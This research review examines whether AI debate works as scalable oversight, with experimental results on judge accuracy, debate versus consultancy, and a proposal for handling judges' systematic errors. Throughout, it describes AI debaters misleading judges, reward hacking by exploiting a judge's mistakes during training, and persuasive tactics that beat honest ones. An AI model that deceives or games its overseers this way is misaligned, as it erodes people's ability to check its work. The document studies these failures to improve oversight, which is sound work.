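An AI system's advantage over human advocates doesn't show whether debate between two copies of it works as oversight. Suppose one model beats human debaters 60 percent of the time and its successor 80 percent. Suppose also that the true side wins 75 percent of debates between two copies of the older model. The newer model's higher win rate against humans is consistent with that figure rising to 85 percent when two of its copies debate, because it is better at exposing lies, or falling to 60 percent, because it is better at telling them.

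The truth advantage matters most, along with whether it persists as both debaters become more skilled. When two copies of the same model debate, the judge's accuracy measures this advantage directly. Researchers also need to measure the judge's accuracy without a debate, because the judge may already know some of the answers.

The gap in skill between AI and humans matters when a human argues against an AI. Suppose an AI system proposes changes to a factory's safety procedures, an engineer argues against the dangerous ones, and a manager decides. If the two debaters were equally skilled and the truth advantage were 1.07 on the log-odds scale, as in the example at the start of the report, the engineer would stop 74 percent of the dangerous changes. If the AI had a skill effect of 1.5, the engineer would stop only 39 percent. Replacing the engineer with a second copy of the AI would restore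 the 74 percent rate, but only if being right helped as much between two skilled debaters as between two weaker ones.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Michael and colleagues used human debaters in 2023 partly as stand-ins for future AI systems, because GPT-4 was not yet good at arguing. When skilled humans replaced GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78 to 84 percent after debates and fell from 80 to 74 percent after consultancies. Supporters of debate hope for this pattern, in which more skilled arguing makes judges more accurate as long as there is an opponent. However, neither change was statistically significant.

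Errors in consultancy fell because GPT-4 misled the judge only 13 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 40 percent for human consultants. In 46 percent of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 25 percent the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply.

Khan and colleagues varied the skill of AI debaters more systematically in 2024. They had models write up to 16 versions of an argument and used another model to choose the most persuasive one. The table shows how often judges found the right answer when the most persuasive models debated.

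| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The language models acting as judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The debate result is encouraging because the researchers selected the arguments only for persuasiveness, without using the right answers.

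It also has limits. The debaters' training had encouraged honesty, so they may have been unusually bad at lying. The judges could also rely on quotations that software had checked against the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to win debates against copies of themselves, using the same set of reading questions. The judge's accuracy improved by about 4 percent, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

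### Debates in which nothing is hidden

When debaters can read a story that the judge can't, the judge learns something from almost any quotation. A harder test of debate is a maths or logic problem that everyone can see but the debaters are better at solving. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested both situations across nine tasks, using language models as judges.

Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, both when the text was hidden from the judge and when nothing was hidden. But when nothing was hidden, debate helped little or not at all compared with letting the judge answer alone. The weakest judge did better alone, and so did a judge that was the same model as the debaters. The advantage of arguing for the correct answer seemed to grow slightly with the debaters' skill when the judge couldn't see the text, but there was no clear trend on the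 other tasks. Debate may therefore need a judge who can follow the arguments but would answer less accurately without them.

Most experiments force one debater to defend a wrong answer, but in the original proposal debaters choose their own answers and may even agree. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* came closer by studying cases where one debater argued for the answer it would have given anyway. That answer was right in 71 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the type of task. Judges who heard a debate noticed a wrong answer much more often than judges who heard a lone consultant make the same choice, though they accepted a right answer slightly less often. That is probably a good tradeoff for oversight, since the purpose is to catch the AI's mistakes.

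In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a weak judge. A model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. Neither the solver nor the critic had to defend an answer it considered wrong.

In three of the five combinations of debater and judge, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the model that wrote the solution. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, and most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong ones. In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference.

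The successful combinations differed from the others in that the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on a debate.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in that study, and almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three turns to one. These results are in tension with the theory. In the prime number example, debate works because the debaters go back and forth until they reach something the judge can check. In the experiments, debate may have helped by giving the judge more information or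 a second opinion rather than by exposing the debater who was wrong.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

In the original proposal, the judge's verdicts also train the debaters. This allows reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They compared training in which the judge received only the solution with training in which it also received an opponent's response.

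Debate reduced reward hacking. When no critic argued against the model, its scores kept rising while its solutions got worse. Adding a critic kept the judge's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones roughly steady. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without debate, and then stayed close to that level. The benefit depended on restricting the critic, which otherwise learned to exploit the judge.

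Compared with the earlier studies, this is more direct evidence that the truth advantage can last while both debaters improve. But it comes from maths problems with definite answers, judged by a language model. Training with human judges could go differently, because people make different mistakes than language models do.

### Human judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested 68 people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19. Half accepted the mainstream scientific view and half were sceptical of it. Participants judged whether claims were true or false, before and after a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o. The table shows how often they were right.

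| Participants | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% and 70.1% | 61.4% and 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% and 71.1% | 63.4% and 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% and 69.0% | 59.3% and 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream participants and sceptics, so it did not work mainly for people who already trust scientists. Consultancy affected the two groups differently. As a result, final accuracy was 15 points higher after debate than after consultancy among mainstream participants, but only 5 points higher among sceptics, and the 5-point difference was not statistically significant.

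When a mainstream participant started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the participant switched about 60 percent of the time. Debate seems to have protected people from this by giving them the other side. The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, though, so the results are less certain than they would be with 896 different people.

Carro and colleagues asked participants about less familiar topics in science and technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate, but it did not improve after a consultancy (51.3 to 48.8 percent).

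The contrast between debate and consultancy is weaker than it looks. Judging from the percentages, 92 people read a debate and 80 had a consultancy. With groups of that size, the 9-point difference in final accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 points. The debate group also started below 50 percent, so even people who changed their answers at random would have tended to improve. Their final accuracy of 57.6 percent is not reliably better than guessing.

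Voting helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined the independent verdicts of people who had read the same kind of debate, the majority was right 62.5 percent of the time, up from 43.1 percent before the debate. Giving more weight to confident people raised the final figure to 65.3 percent. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, as participants were right 63.0 percent of the time after the debate and 62.2 percent after discussing it.

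As with juries, a majority vote magnifies whatever leaning the individual judges have, including a shared misconception. If each of three judges were right 40 percent of the time, the majority would be right only 35 percent of the time.

Overseers could also use only the verdicts judges are confident about. In the study by Khan and colleagues, discarding verdicts with less than 75 percent confidence left 65 percent of the questions and raised accuracy from 88 to 94 percent. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the strictest filter raised accuracy to 75 percent but discarded more than two-thirds of the verdicts.

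Language models gained little from the debates that had helped people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. Three other commercial models changed by about 3 points or less. The debates probably added few facts that these models didn't already have. Giving the models false beliefs to start with produced larger gains in some but not others.

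Groups of identical models also tended to conform. In groups of three, a model in the minority switched away from a right answer in 26 percent of cases, but from a wrong answer in only 18 percent. The pattern reversed in groups of different models. A jury of copies of one model therefore adds little protection.

### Allowing for the judge's systematic mistakes

If developers knew which questions people get wrong, they could avoid those questions. A post by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, assumes instead that the judge is wrong about at most a small share of questions, ε, and that nobody knows which ones. It proposes changing the rules of debate so that an argument has to work even if the mistakes fall on the questions where they do the most damage.

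Under the new rules, the debater who opposes a claim can replace the judge's answers to any questions they choose, up to a fraction ε of the total. If a debate draws on 100 questions and ε is 5 percent, the opponent can change five answers. A claim that depends on a single answer will therefore lose, while one with seven independent reasons, each enough to establish it, will survive. With debaters of unlimited ability, a claim wins only if some argument for it would hold up whichever 5 percent of the answers the judge got wrong.

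The opponent can't list every question it would reject when there are billions. UK AISI suggests saving a copy of the opponent before the debate and asking the copy about each question separately. Researchers could test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject more than its share. They would reset it before each question so it couldn't adjust its answers to fit earlier ones.

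The unsolved problem is which questions to count when measuring how often people are wrong. People might be wrong about only 1 percent of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could steer the argument towards strange questions that people mostly get wrong, and the 1 percent figure would not apply to those debates. Developers can see which questions their trained debaters put to the judge, but they would still have to estimate how often the judge gets those questions wrong.

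A commenter on the post also warned that all the questions bearing on a narrow topic might together make up less than 1 percent of the total. The opponent could then change every relevant answer and defeat even a true claim. The discussion includes suggestions for choosing ε. One is to have teams of experts spend longer on the questions and compare their answers with the judge's. Another is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little, so that the level of safety would depend on how much developers can require while still making useful progress.

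Mock jury methods could help with the first suggestion. Researchers could take questions from real AI debates, give them to ordinary judges and to experts with much more time, and look for topics or styles of argument that regularly mislead the ordinary judges. This would miss any mistakes that the experts also make.

### How far the comparison with a trial holds

Trials are the best-known example of using a contest to find the truth. Michael and colleagues discuss several criticisms of trials. The side with the better lawyer may win, prosecutors often have more resources than the defence, and lawyers may surprise their opponents with evidence they kept secret. A debate between two copies of one model with the same documents avoids most of these problems.

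Some legal systems instead have a neutral magistrate investigate the case. An AI could do this only if developers could already make it look for the truth, which is the problem debate is supposed to solve.

The biggest difference between trials and AI debate is that AI training repeats the contest many times before the same kind of judge. A lawyer argues a limited number of cases, usually before a different jury each time, and may never learn what persuaded the jurors. A model in training can argue thousands of cases, and each verdict changes how it argues the next. Liu and colleagues found that presentation alone can sway human judges, and this repetition makes their finding more worrying. If a misleading tactic works slightly more often than an honest one, a lawyer might never notice, but training could turn it into a habit. An experiment with untrained debaters can therefore reveal a judge's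 weakness without measuring how much harm it would do after training.

Training could also make debaters worse at exposing lies. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and, because they no longer encounter lies, forget how to refute them. One debater then starts lying again and wins for a while.

Courts also limit what advocates can do. They exclude some unreliable or prejudicial evidence, punish people who lie under oath, and usually require each side to share some documents before trial. The table compares these and other trial safeguards with the experiments on AI debate described above.

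| Trial safeguard | Have these experiments tested it? | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Several decision-makers | Yes | Independent votes helped people, but discussion added nothing |
| Questions from the judge | Yes | No gain in accuracy |
| A chance to reply | Yes | No measurable gain after the first statements |
| Committing to a case in advance | Only with images | The truthful side won 88.9% of the time with it and 74.4% without |
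| Checking quotations | Used in the debates about stories | Khan and colleagues doubt debate would work there without it |
| Equal access to documents | Used, but not compared with unequal access | Unknown |
| Cross-examination of a witness who can't change the story | No | UK AISI proposes a version of it |
| Excluding prejudicial or misleading arguments | No | Unknown |
| A fixed penalty for lying | No | Unknown |

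A penalty for lying seems the most promising of the untested safeguards. In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment with human experts, a one-dollar penalty helped people answer difficult maths questions much more than hearing the experts' reasons did. Training can penalise a model by lowering its score instead of taking money.

Under the original proposal, the judge would vote against any debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest debaters sometimes make mistakes and judges can't always tell whether someone has lied. Their judges usually voted against obvious liars anyway, but in some debates the dishonest side won by convincing the judge that the honest side had lied. Researchers could run the same debates with and without the rule and count how often it penalizes a debater who was telling the truth.
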